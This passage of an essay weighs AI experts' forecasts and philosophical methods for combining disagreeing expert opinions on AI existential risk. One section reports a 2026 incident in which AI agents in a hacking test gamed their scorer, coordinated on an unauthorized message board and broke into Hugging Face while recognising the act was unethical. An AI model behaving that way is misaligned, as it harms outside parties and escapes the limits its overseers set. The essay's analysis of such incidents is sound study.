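| LeCun: within five years nobody will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | 2025 | Due in 2030; LLMs are still central | Nothing yet |
| LeCun: no human-level AI within two years | 2025 | Due in January 2027 | Supports caution about dates only |
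| Ng: controlling AI is as remote a problem as overpopulation on Mars | 2015 | Ng called for such work in 2026 | His argument from timing fails; his engineering argument doesn't |
| Mitchell: no AI system comes close to humanlike abstraction | 2021 | True then; scores have since soared, partly through unintended rules | Weakens doubts about near-term ability |
| Hinton: AI will outdo radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | 2016 | Hospitals still want more radiologists | Weakens forecasts of rapid replacement |
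| *AI 2027*: a detailed timetable of progress | 2025 | Measured progress ran at about two-thirds of the forecast speed | Moves the danger later |
| Amodei: AI will replace the work of all software developers within a year | 2026 | Due in January 2027; looks wrong | Weakens forecasts of rapid replacement |

Eight forecasts are too few to give a meaningful hit rate, and people remember conspicuous misses best. The table leaves out LeCun's best prediction, for instance. In the mid-2000s, hand-designed methods beat the neural networks he favored at recognizing images because data sets were small and computers slow, but he stuck with neural networks and was right. In 2022 he cited this history as a reason for patience with his current ideas, which he said might take the field five or ten years to accept.

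### What a model can learn from text

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said it was obvious to people that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this". By 2023, chatbots trained overwhelmingly on text could easily answer questions about this example and about variations such as a mug on a tray or a suitcase on a cart.

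LeCun was looking for a sentence stating the rule that objects move with whatever they rest on. But people often write about carrying trays and moving furniture, and their sentences make sense only if the rule holds. That was apparently enough for a model to learn it. His defenders can say that answering correctly in words is very different from handling real objects, and robots remain clumsy. However, LeCun himself chose the example as something that text could not teach.

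He used the forecast to support his view that LLMs will stall because they lack information about the physical world, so its failure weakens that view. His argument that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate did not depend on the forecast.

He seems to have softened his position on reasoning as well. At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in January 2025, he named reasoning as one of four abilities essential to intelligent behavior and said that LLMs were capable of none of them. Capacity reported that he later told Axios AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", which is a much easier claim to defend.

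### Forecasts that fall due in 2027 and later

AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports that at the same session LeCun predicted LLMs would last another three to five years, after which "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. The forecast period ends in January 2030. Even then the forecast may be hard to settle, because a future system could combine an LLM with a world model, and people could disagree about which one is central.

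He also said that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, or by January 2027. He will probably be right by his own standard, which requires physical understanding that current systems lack.

Amodei has a forecast due the same month. Fortune reports that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI would take over everything software developers do within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. The forecast about developers looks wrong. NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* cites data from the job site Indeed, where American postings for software developers rose by nearly 15% between February 2025 and June 2026 while postings overall fell by 7%. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase, so beginners gained much less.

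Ng says the growth happened because AI makes programmers more productive, so companies want more of them. He also says that AI "just doesn't work that well yet" and can't eliminate most jobs. His view on employment has so far matched events better than Amodei's, but it is little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, because an AI system can break into a company's network without any programmer there losing their job.

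### Abstract puzzles

Mitchell seldom attaches dates to her claims, so events can rarely prove her wrong. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) she wrote that no AI system of the time came close to forming abstractions as people do. Two years later her group tested GPT-4 on puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%.

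Scores then rose quickly. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on Chollet's original test within the official cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of that test for about fifty cents a puzzle. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set, on which the best systems at first scored in single digits. By December 2025 one system had passed 50%.

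The third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, came out in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. People can complete all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored about half a percent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which gives every company's model the same supporting software, and 99.9% with supporting software that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, and it is still a large increase in six months. The foundation added that it was not claiming the model had general intelligence.

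Anyone who expected systems built on LLMs to stay bad at unfamiliar problems was wrong. Chollet, whose puzzles exposed this weakness, said in 2025 that he now expected general AI in about five years rather than ten. This doesn't contradict his 2017 argument against runaway self-improvement, which doesn't depend on when general AI arrives.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether models found the rule that the puzzle's author had in mind, by having them state their rule in words along with each answer. If every example keeps only the tallest shape, and that shape always has the color with the highest code number, a model that keeps the highest number would answer correctly without noticing height. When the puzzles came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the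 intended idea far less often and relied on surface features. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it.

Mitchell was right that a model can score high with a shallow method, but models have scored higher than she expected. The September scores on unfamiliar games also count against the doubts she expressed to Riley in March about how LLMs handle new situations, unless a check of the models' rules finds shortcuts there too.

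The finding about unintended rules is also less reassuring than it first appears. A rule that fits a puzzle's examples but misses the author's meaning does no harm, but concerned experts fear that a system able to act may similarly satisfy the wording of its instructions in a way nobody wanted.

### Radiologists and *AI 2027*

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and radiologists still have work. The Mayo Clinic told The New York Times in 2025 that it employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the same newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

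Hinton had a point about images, since software now reads some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also talk to doctors, choose which scans to do and answer for mistakes, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly. Hinton inferred how fast the world would change from what a system could do, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Forecasts of extinction by 2030 often rely on the same inference. His fear of machines with their own subgoals doesn't, so his forecast about radiologists is no evidence against it.

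*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its forecasts include numbers. In April 2025, it predicted that by the middle of that year the best AI agents would fix 85% of the software faults in a standard test called SWE-bench Verified. The best score that summer was about 75%. In early 2026, the team graded its own forecasts and found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the speed in the scenario, while most of its descriptions of events were on track.

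At 65% of the predicted speed, a milestone that the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would come after about 35 months, in early 2028. That delay is a serious error for a company planning next year's budget but changes little for a government deciding whether to prepare. The delay also doesn't test the scenario's best-known claim, that automated research would then accelerate sharply and people would lose control.

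### The break-in at Hugging Face

Numerical forecasts mostly concern what AI can do, while the dispute over existential risk is also about how AI behaves. The best evidence on behavior so far is an event that both sides have cited in their favor.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, gave each one a program to break into, and intended them to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran under reduced safeguards. Because of an oversight, an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the way the test required.

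Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. Within hours they could produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

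More than 90% of the agents using the board at the height of the attack took part in it. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but they joined because they thought it would help the other agents. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They studied only the week of July 7 to 13 and relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the records, including one that had played a small part in the attack. Cotra also worked for years at Open Philanthropy, so the findings don't come from outside EA circles. But OpenAI, which had reason to play the matter down, gives the same broad account.

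### What each side would have expected

According to Constantin, LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed badly built sandboxes. He is right that the containment failed, and in a sense he is right about the agents, since they were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set. But OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true, because a robot that disables a bystander to fetch coffee is also doing what it was asked. LeCun was describing the failure that Russell had warned him about in 2019.

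LeCun's record beforehand is mixed. In January 2026 he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to an unofficial summary in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), and the break-in six months later supports that warning. But a year before the warning, he had said at Davos that LLMs, though "intrinsically unsafe", were not particularly dangerous because they were "not particularly smart either". These agents were smart enough to organize a break-in that lasted for days. He had also said in 2019 that only "ridiculously stupid" people would build powerful machines without safeguards, but OpenAI's engineers are not stupid and still left gaps in theirs.

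Ng said "these are engineering problems to be solved", NDTV Profit reported. If he is right, engineers should find faults while they are small and fix them, making the next system safer. The attack fits the first part of that prediction fairly well, since it did limited damage and OpenAI studied it. The months before the attack fit badly, because OpenAI had a smaller version of the problem for weeks and did not stop the larger one. In a summary with the same title as the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

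METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants the companies to log incidents systematically and open the worst cases to deeper investigation, preferably by outsiders. Aviation became safe in much the same way. Ng's forecast will have succeeded if the companies do this and incidents become rarer and milder as the systems improve, but worsening incidents would cast doubt on his comparison with aircraft.

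Concerned experts would have expected a system with a goal to find a route nobody intended, gather access along the way, and carry on even when it could tell that people would object, and all three happened. Hinton warned in September that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. Breaking into Hugging Face was a subgoal no one had assigned, though it had nothing to do with getting rid of anybody.

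Some of their other expectations did worse. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their cheating was aimed at the automated scorer. Some agents, instead of preserving themselves, deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Russell could reply that staying switched on is useful to a machine only while it helps with the goal, and that many of these agents had little chance of passing anyway. That is fair, but an argument consistent with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice is less useful for predicting behavior than its popular versions suggest.

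Mitchell's objection to words like "scheming" applies here too. The investigators know about the agents' reasons only from text the agents generated, which may not reflect what produced the action. A cautious reader can drop all talk of motives and still conclude that the agents broke into another company's systems without being told to.

The incident is therefore strong evidence against the view that capable agents stay within bounds by default, but few of the skeptics had predicted that they would. LeCun never trusted LLMs, and Ng expects faults. The incident counts more against the skeptics' confidence that builders will install adequate safeguards in time, because the safeguards in question were fairly ordinary.

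### What a wrong forecast about capability leaves standing

Suppose a skeptic has two reasons to think the risk is low. She is 80% sure that AI won't become powerful enough to be dangerous, and 95% sure that, if it does, engineers will keep it under control. Her estimate of the risk is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. AI then improves much faster than she expected, and she becomes only 20% sure of her first reason. Her estimate quadruples to 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, but it stays low because she is still 95% sure that engineers would keep powerful AI under control. If the first reason had been her only one, her estimate would have gone from 20% to 80%.

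The calculation assumes that her confidence in control doesn't depend on AI being weak. LeCun's confidence partly does. His remark at Davos shows that he thought unsafe LLMs were tolerable because they weren't smart. If the skeptic had reasoned the same way, the surprise might also cut her confidence in control from 95% to 60%, and the risk would be 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The percentages are invented, but they show why it matters whether an expert's reasons are independent of each other.

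Of the skeptics' arguments, events have most weakened the one that current systems are too limited to do serious harm, along with LeCun's formula for compounding errors, which he used to support it. LeCun's claim that machines have no inborn wish to dominate does not depend on his forecasts, and neither does Mitchell's doubt that a system's intelligence is independent of its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities does not depend on how capable LLMs become.

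A wrong forecast can also lower trust in the forecaster, but only on claims that listeners have to take on that person's word. LeCun's mistake about the table is a reason to give less weight to his unexplained hunches about what LLMs will never do, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to give less weight to his hunches about how quickly AI will change society. Amodei's deadline for software developers can pass without weakening the argument that humans could lose control over several decades, because that argument doesn't depend on such a deadline.

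## Combining the testimony of skeptical and concerned experts

LeCun and Hinton have both predicted some things well and others badly. A few checkable forecasts are not enough to show whether to trust an expert's prediction about whether engineers will build adequate safeguards in time. A reader who can't judge the question alone still has to decide what to believe when LeCun and Hinton disagree.

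Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between rival experts. He considers what the layperson can follow of their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their possible biases and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether the astronomers were right. A forecast of extinction can never be checked this way, so it is tempting to count how many experts are on each side.

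### When another believer adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand such followers make his opinion no more credible than it would be with none, just as ten newspapers that print the same wire story give a reader only one report.

He backs this up with probability theory. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

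P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) ÷ P(X and Y believe H, if H is false)

This equals X's own likelihood ratio multiplied by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the last line are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is still 1. Y's opinion counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

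Suppose an academic signs four in five of the open letters that Bengio signs. If she chooses them for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, her signature adds no evidence to his. It does add some if she tends to turn down the mistaken ones. According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can count as additional evidence if she reached it independently, like another eyewitness. It can also count if she heard the first expert's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that they failed.

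A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to side with scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists rely more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is some reason not to. Goldman disagreed because he thinks it is extremely common for two people in the same field to have learned from the same third person, even if they never influenced each other. AI research fits this description, since LeCun once worked under Hinton and thousands of younger researchers learned from one or the other. It is therefore safer to assume some dependence among the experts in both camps.

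### Followers who choose their leaders well

Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, rejects Goldman's rule and says the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, explains the objection through climate science and finds it persuasive. Even if most climate scientists simply accept what a few colleagues have found, they are good at telling which colleagues know what they are talking about, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. Their acceptance is therefore evidence that those few are reliable, and so evidence for the findings.

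Meta-expertise adds a limited amount of evidence. Suppose a listener can't tell whether Hinton is a good judge of AI risk or no better than a coin flip. If he is a good judge, he would voice concern 80% of the time if the risk were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 4. If he is no better than a coin flip, he would voice concern half the time in either case. If the listener thinks both possibilities equally likely, Hinton's warning has a ratio of about 1.9. Then a dozen colleagues who know his work say that they accept his view, and the listener becomes 80% sure that he is a good judge. The ratio rises to about 2.8. More colleagues accepting his view can't raise it above 4, because their support is evidence that he is a good judge but doesn't improve his judgment.

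Jennifer Lackey raised a related objection in 2013, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence* using an example about cheating. A student who can't solve a logic problem looks at the papers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one. The majority answer seems clearly better supported until the student learns that Chad copied from Beth. Lackey replies that whether Chad's agreement counts depends on how he copied. If he considered whether Beth was reliable and whether her answer fitted what he already knew, his agreement is worth something. If he would have copied any answer, he is less rational than the others, and that alone is a reason to ignore him.

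Barnett agrees that a careful copier can add evidence, but he argues that some opinions add none even when everyone is rational and nobody copied. For example, there might be two ways to tell a chicken's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If one person uses head movements and says a chicken is female, while millions use the strut and say it is male, the odds are still even, because the millions have just repeated one test.

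Barnett therefore asks whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If knowing Beth's answer makes Chad's certain, his adds no evidence. Two opinions are fully independent if, whether we assume the claim is true or false, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. Many cases lie in between. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answer but catches half of her mistakes. When he agrees with her, the shared answer is 91% likely to be right. It would be 83% if he copied blindly and 96% if he were as accurate as Beth and worked alone.

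Barnett's test matters for the AI dispute because experts there probably share arguments more often than they copy one another. People who accept that open-ended goals give a machine reasons to resist shutdown will tend to worry, and people who reason from the history of aircraft will tend to expect engineers to cope. Ten people who apply the same argument provide only slightly more evidence that it is sound than one person would, with the extra coming from each person's chance to find a flaw. The variety of the skeptics' arguments therefore gives their testimony more weight. Someone who had heard only Ng's engineering argument could not have predicted that Mitchell would argue from the psychology of intelligence.

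### Whether the experts should move toward each other

Hinton and LeCun have known each other's opinions for years, and neither has given way. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) thinks that people in this position should give way if each regards the other as a peer, meaning someone equally good at evaluating the question. He calls this the equal weight view. If someone favored her own answer whenever she and a peer disagreed, then after many disagreements she would conclude that the peer had made most of the mistakes and that she was the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because her only evidence would be the disagreements themselves.

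Elga also considers the objection that the equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial subject. Someone with 99 peers would also have to give her own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight. Elga denies that the view goes this far, because people in messy disputes usually disagree about many connected questions too, and so have grounds for not treating each other as peers. This could apply to Hinton and LeCun, who also disagree about how far today's AI systems can go.

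Discounting the other side's testimony as unreliable is easy to abuse. Christensen wants people to judge their opponents on grounds other than the disputed claim. Otherwise a believer can always reason that she is right, so anyone who disagrees must be wrong and can be ignored. By this standard, LeCun can't dismiss worried researchers as paranoid just because they fear AI, and they can't call him complacent just because he is calm.

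Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, though he admits it looks right in simple cases. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favor their own. But people who have studied the same evidence may have interpreted it well or badly. Kelly defends the "total evidence view", on which what they should believe after a disagreement depends on both that evidence and everyone's opinions.

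Kelly also describes two people with the same evidence, one of whom puts the probability of a hypothesis at 70% and the other a little lower. Each considers the other's estimate perfectly reasonable, so it is hard to see why either should have to change theirs. Defenders of equal weight can answer that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, but that is an extreme claim. It seems especially unlikely to hold for human extinction by AI, where the evidence is thin.

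Readers outside the dispute don't have to decide whether experts who disagree should revise their views. Philosophers on both sides of that question can accept that expert opinion is evidence for someone who has little else to go on, though readers who can follow some of the arguments should weigh those too. The experts' stubbornness also makes their opinions easier to combine. If Hinton and LeCun had each moved toward the other, each one's estimate would already reflect both opinions, and combining the estimates would count each opinion twice.

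### Two concerned experts and a skeptic

Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* recommends a Bayesian approach to weighing opinions that can handle many parties, unequal expertise and dependence between opinions. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose an expert voices concern with probability 0.6 if the risk is real, meaning large enough to deserve priority now, and 0.3 if it isn't.

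1. One concerned expert has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.3, which is 2.
2. Two independent concerned experts have a ratio of 2 × 2, or 4.
3. A skeptic has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57.
4. All three together have a ratio of 4 × 0.57, or about 2.3.

A reader who began 50% sure that the risk is real would be 80% sure after hearing the two concerned experts and 70% sure after also hearing the skeptic. A reader who began at 5% would rise to about 17%, then fall to 11%. Both should lower their estimates after hearing the skeptic, but not all the way back to where they started. With these inputs, about five skeptics would cancel out four concerned experts.

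The result could easily point the other way. If 90% of AI researchers would voice concern when the risk is real and 60% would even when it isn't, a concerned expert has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A skeptic has a ratio of 0.25, because skepticism would be rare if the risk were real. Two concerned experts and one skeptic would then count slightly against the risk, with a combined ratio of about 0.56. If worry is rarer, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, the same three experts would have a combined ratio of about 27 in favor of the risk. An opinion is therefore stronger evidence if experts would seldom hold it when it is false.

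How a reader finds the experts also matters. If somebody searches through twenty experts and presents two who are concerned, the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 imply that the chance of finding at least two is almost 100% if the risk is real and about 99% if it isn't. The two warnings would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 instead of 4. An advocate who lists only worried experts, or only skeptics, therefore gives the audience almost no evidence about whether the risk is real.

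These calculations treat the experts as independent, which would be absurd for large groups. In the 2023 survey, at least 540 researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and roughly 330 put it at 1% or less. Suppose all of them were independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for each researcher in the first group and 0.57 for each in the second. The odds that the risk is real would then be about 10^82 to 1, which is far more confidence than a survey can justify.

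### How many voices a crowd is worth

The statisticians' remedy is to work out the effective number of experts, the number of fully independent ones who would carry as much information as the actual group. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who study how to combine forecasts, analyzed the problem in 1985. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

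effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The group counts in full if the correlation r is 0 and as a single person if r is 1. For values in between, the effective number of experts cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a million experts count for less than two independent ones.

The correlation in the formula is between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Two accurate thermometers agree closely, and that is no reason to discount either. Their readings are less useful if both hang in the same patch of sunlight and read too high on the same days.

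Suppose there are ten skeptics and five concerned experts. Nobody has measured the correlations within either group, so the table uses several possible values. The last column shows how they change the verdict. It multiplies 0.57 raised to the effective number of skeptics by 2 raised to the effective number of concerned experts. This is a rough approximation, because the formula for effective numbers is meant for numerical estimates, not yes-or-no opinions.

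| Correlations | Ten skeptics count as | Five concerned experts count as | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics 0.5, concerned 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Skeptics 0.2, concerned 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| None in either group | 10 | 5 | 0.12 |

A reader who started at 50% would end up at 71% in the first row, 30% in the second and 11% in the third, even though the fifteen people and their opinions are the same in each. The reader's estimate moves away from the view of whichever group they suspect of more groupthink, so each side has an incentive to accuse the other of it.

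Evidence about shared causes can only suggest which row is closest. A separate correlation for each pair of experts would be more accurate, with a higher one for LeCun and Ng because both are committed to open models, but that would require even more numbers that nobody has.

### Averaging 10% and 0.01%

Counting experts as concerned or skeptical loses information, because an expert who says 10% and one who says 90% are both concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can be useful to treat any difference in confidence as a disagreement. By that standard, two people can disagree sharply even if both expect humanity to survive. Suppose a concerned expert puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and a skeptic puts it at 0.01%, figures close to the ones people associate with Hinton and LeCun. Suppose also that both figures describe the same event over the same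 period, although published estimates often cover different outcomes and periods.

The simple average is about 5%. The other common rule uses odds instead of probabilities:

1. A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.
2. A chance of 0.01% means odds of 1 to 9,999.
3. Multiplying 9 by 9,999 gives 89,991, whose square root is about 300.
4. Odds of 1 to 300 mean a probability of about 0.33%.

This second rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives a figure one-fifteenth of the average. Elga's principle of giving peers equal weight is consistent with either rule, because both weight the two experts equally. Kelly illustrates the principle with a plain average.

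Taking the average makes sense if one of the experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be the one. Taking the geometric mean makes sense if both estimates are imprecise, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The average hardly depends on how low the low estimate is. If the skeptic had said one in a billion, the average would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.001%. If he had said zero, as Jensen Huang did, the geometric mean would be zero whatever anyone else said.

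The average seems more suitable here because Hinton and LeCun disagree about how intelligent machines will work, so the gap between their estimates isn't just measurement error. The geometric mean also triples to about 1% if the skeptic says 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and nobody has a track record that could show which is right. But the average is sensitive to the higher estimate. It would double to 10% if the concerned expert said 20% instead of 10%, even without any better reason.

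Adding experts also affects the two rules differently. If a second concerned expert also said 10%, the average would rise from 5% to 6.7%, while the geometric mean would triple to 1.1%. These figures assume that all three experts are independent. If the two concerned experts relied on the same argument, a reader could count them as between one and two votes, and each result would fall between its two-expert and three-expert values.

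Neither rule can produce a figure outside the range of the estimates, even when the right answer lies outside it. If two weather forecasters start from a 50% chance of rain and each reach 70% from separate evidence, the combined chance is about 84%. Averaging is safer for AI risk, since most experts have seen the same public evidence. The likelihood-ratio method can support stronger conclusions, but only on the assumption that each expert adds new evidence.

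### Experts who give no number

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to estimate the probability of extinction, so a reader who averages experts' estimates has no number to enter for them. Entering zero would misrepresent their view that nobody knows as a prediction that extinction won't happen. Entering 50% would make them look far more alarmed than almost everyone who gave an estimate. Leaving them out is better, but it ignores their claim that the other experts' figures are unreliable.

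A better approach is to use their testimony to discount everyone else's. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they are right and that expert opinion on this subject contains no information, then in that case experts would voice concern, say, 45% of the time whether or not the risk was real. Averaging that with the original 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.525 and 0.375, so a concerned expert's likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, and a skeptic's rises from 0.57 to 0.76. Both ratios are now closer to 1, so the reader should stay closer to what she believed before she listened to anyone.

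That means readers keep the view they started with, whether they thought the risk negligible or worried about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore makes the starting view more important, and that view needs a defense like any other input. Their separate claim that AI isn't particularly hard to control is skeptical testimony and belongs with LeCun's and Ng's.

Research could improve some of the other inputs. For example, surveys that followed the same researchers for years would show how often they change their minds together, which would help in estimating correlations. But surveys will not show whether to use the average or the geometric mean, or how often experts would have worried if AI were safe.

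### Precaution and its costs

According to the argument from precaution, even a small chance of a bad enough catastrophe justifies paying to reduce that chance. A safety measure is worth adopting if it costs less than the probability of the catastrophe, times the fraction of that probability the measure removes, times the harm the catastrophe would do.

Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. The geometric mean of 0.33% means about 27 million, and the skeptic's figure of 0.01% means 800,000. Few governments would ignore a danger of that size in any other field. Supporters of precaution add that extinction is permanent, while a government that restricted AI unnecessarily could lift its rules.

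Skeptics answer that precaution can kill people too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a pause in AI development delays by one year a medical advance that would have prevented one death in fifty. The pause then costs 1.2 million lives, which is 0.015% of everyone alive, and no later decision can bring those people back. To be worth it, the pause would have to remove:

- 0.3% of the existential risk, if the risk is 5%
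- about 4.5% of it, if the risk is 0.33%
- 150% of it, if the risk is 0.01%

The last condition is impossible to meet, so someone who accepts the skeptic's figure should reject the pause even if it would make AI perfectly safe. At the two pooled figures, the decision depends mostly on how well a pause would work, which in turn depends on whether other countries would also stop and whether researchers would use the time well. Experts on the danger aren't necessarily experts on those questions.

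Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that restrictions on AI development could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. If they are right about a particular rule, it increases the risk by some proportion, so no estimate of the danger could justify it, and a higher estimate would make it look worse. Readers who think the danger is large therefore have the most reason to check whether a proposed rule would reduce it.

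The calculation also depends on whether it includes people who might live in the future, as longtermists think it should. If there are a trillion of them, the skeptic's 0.01% means 100 million expected lives lost, and the pause would be worthwhile if it removed 1.2% of the risk. The gap between the skeptic's and the concerned expert's estimates would then matter much less to the decision. Longtermists may accept this result, but critics see it as a reason to distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny, unverifiable probability by an enormous number.

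Measures that do little harm to society avoid most of this dispute. Suppose stronger test environments and independent incident reports did as much harm as 1,000 deaths and removed 1% of the risk. They would be worth adopting at any probability of extinction above about 0.00125%, an eighth of the skeptic's figure. Ng already wants more work on tests and safeguards, and LeCun complains that OpenAI's sandboxes leak, so neither would have to change his mind about extinction to support them.
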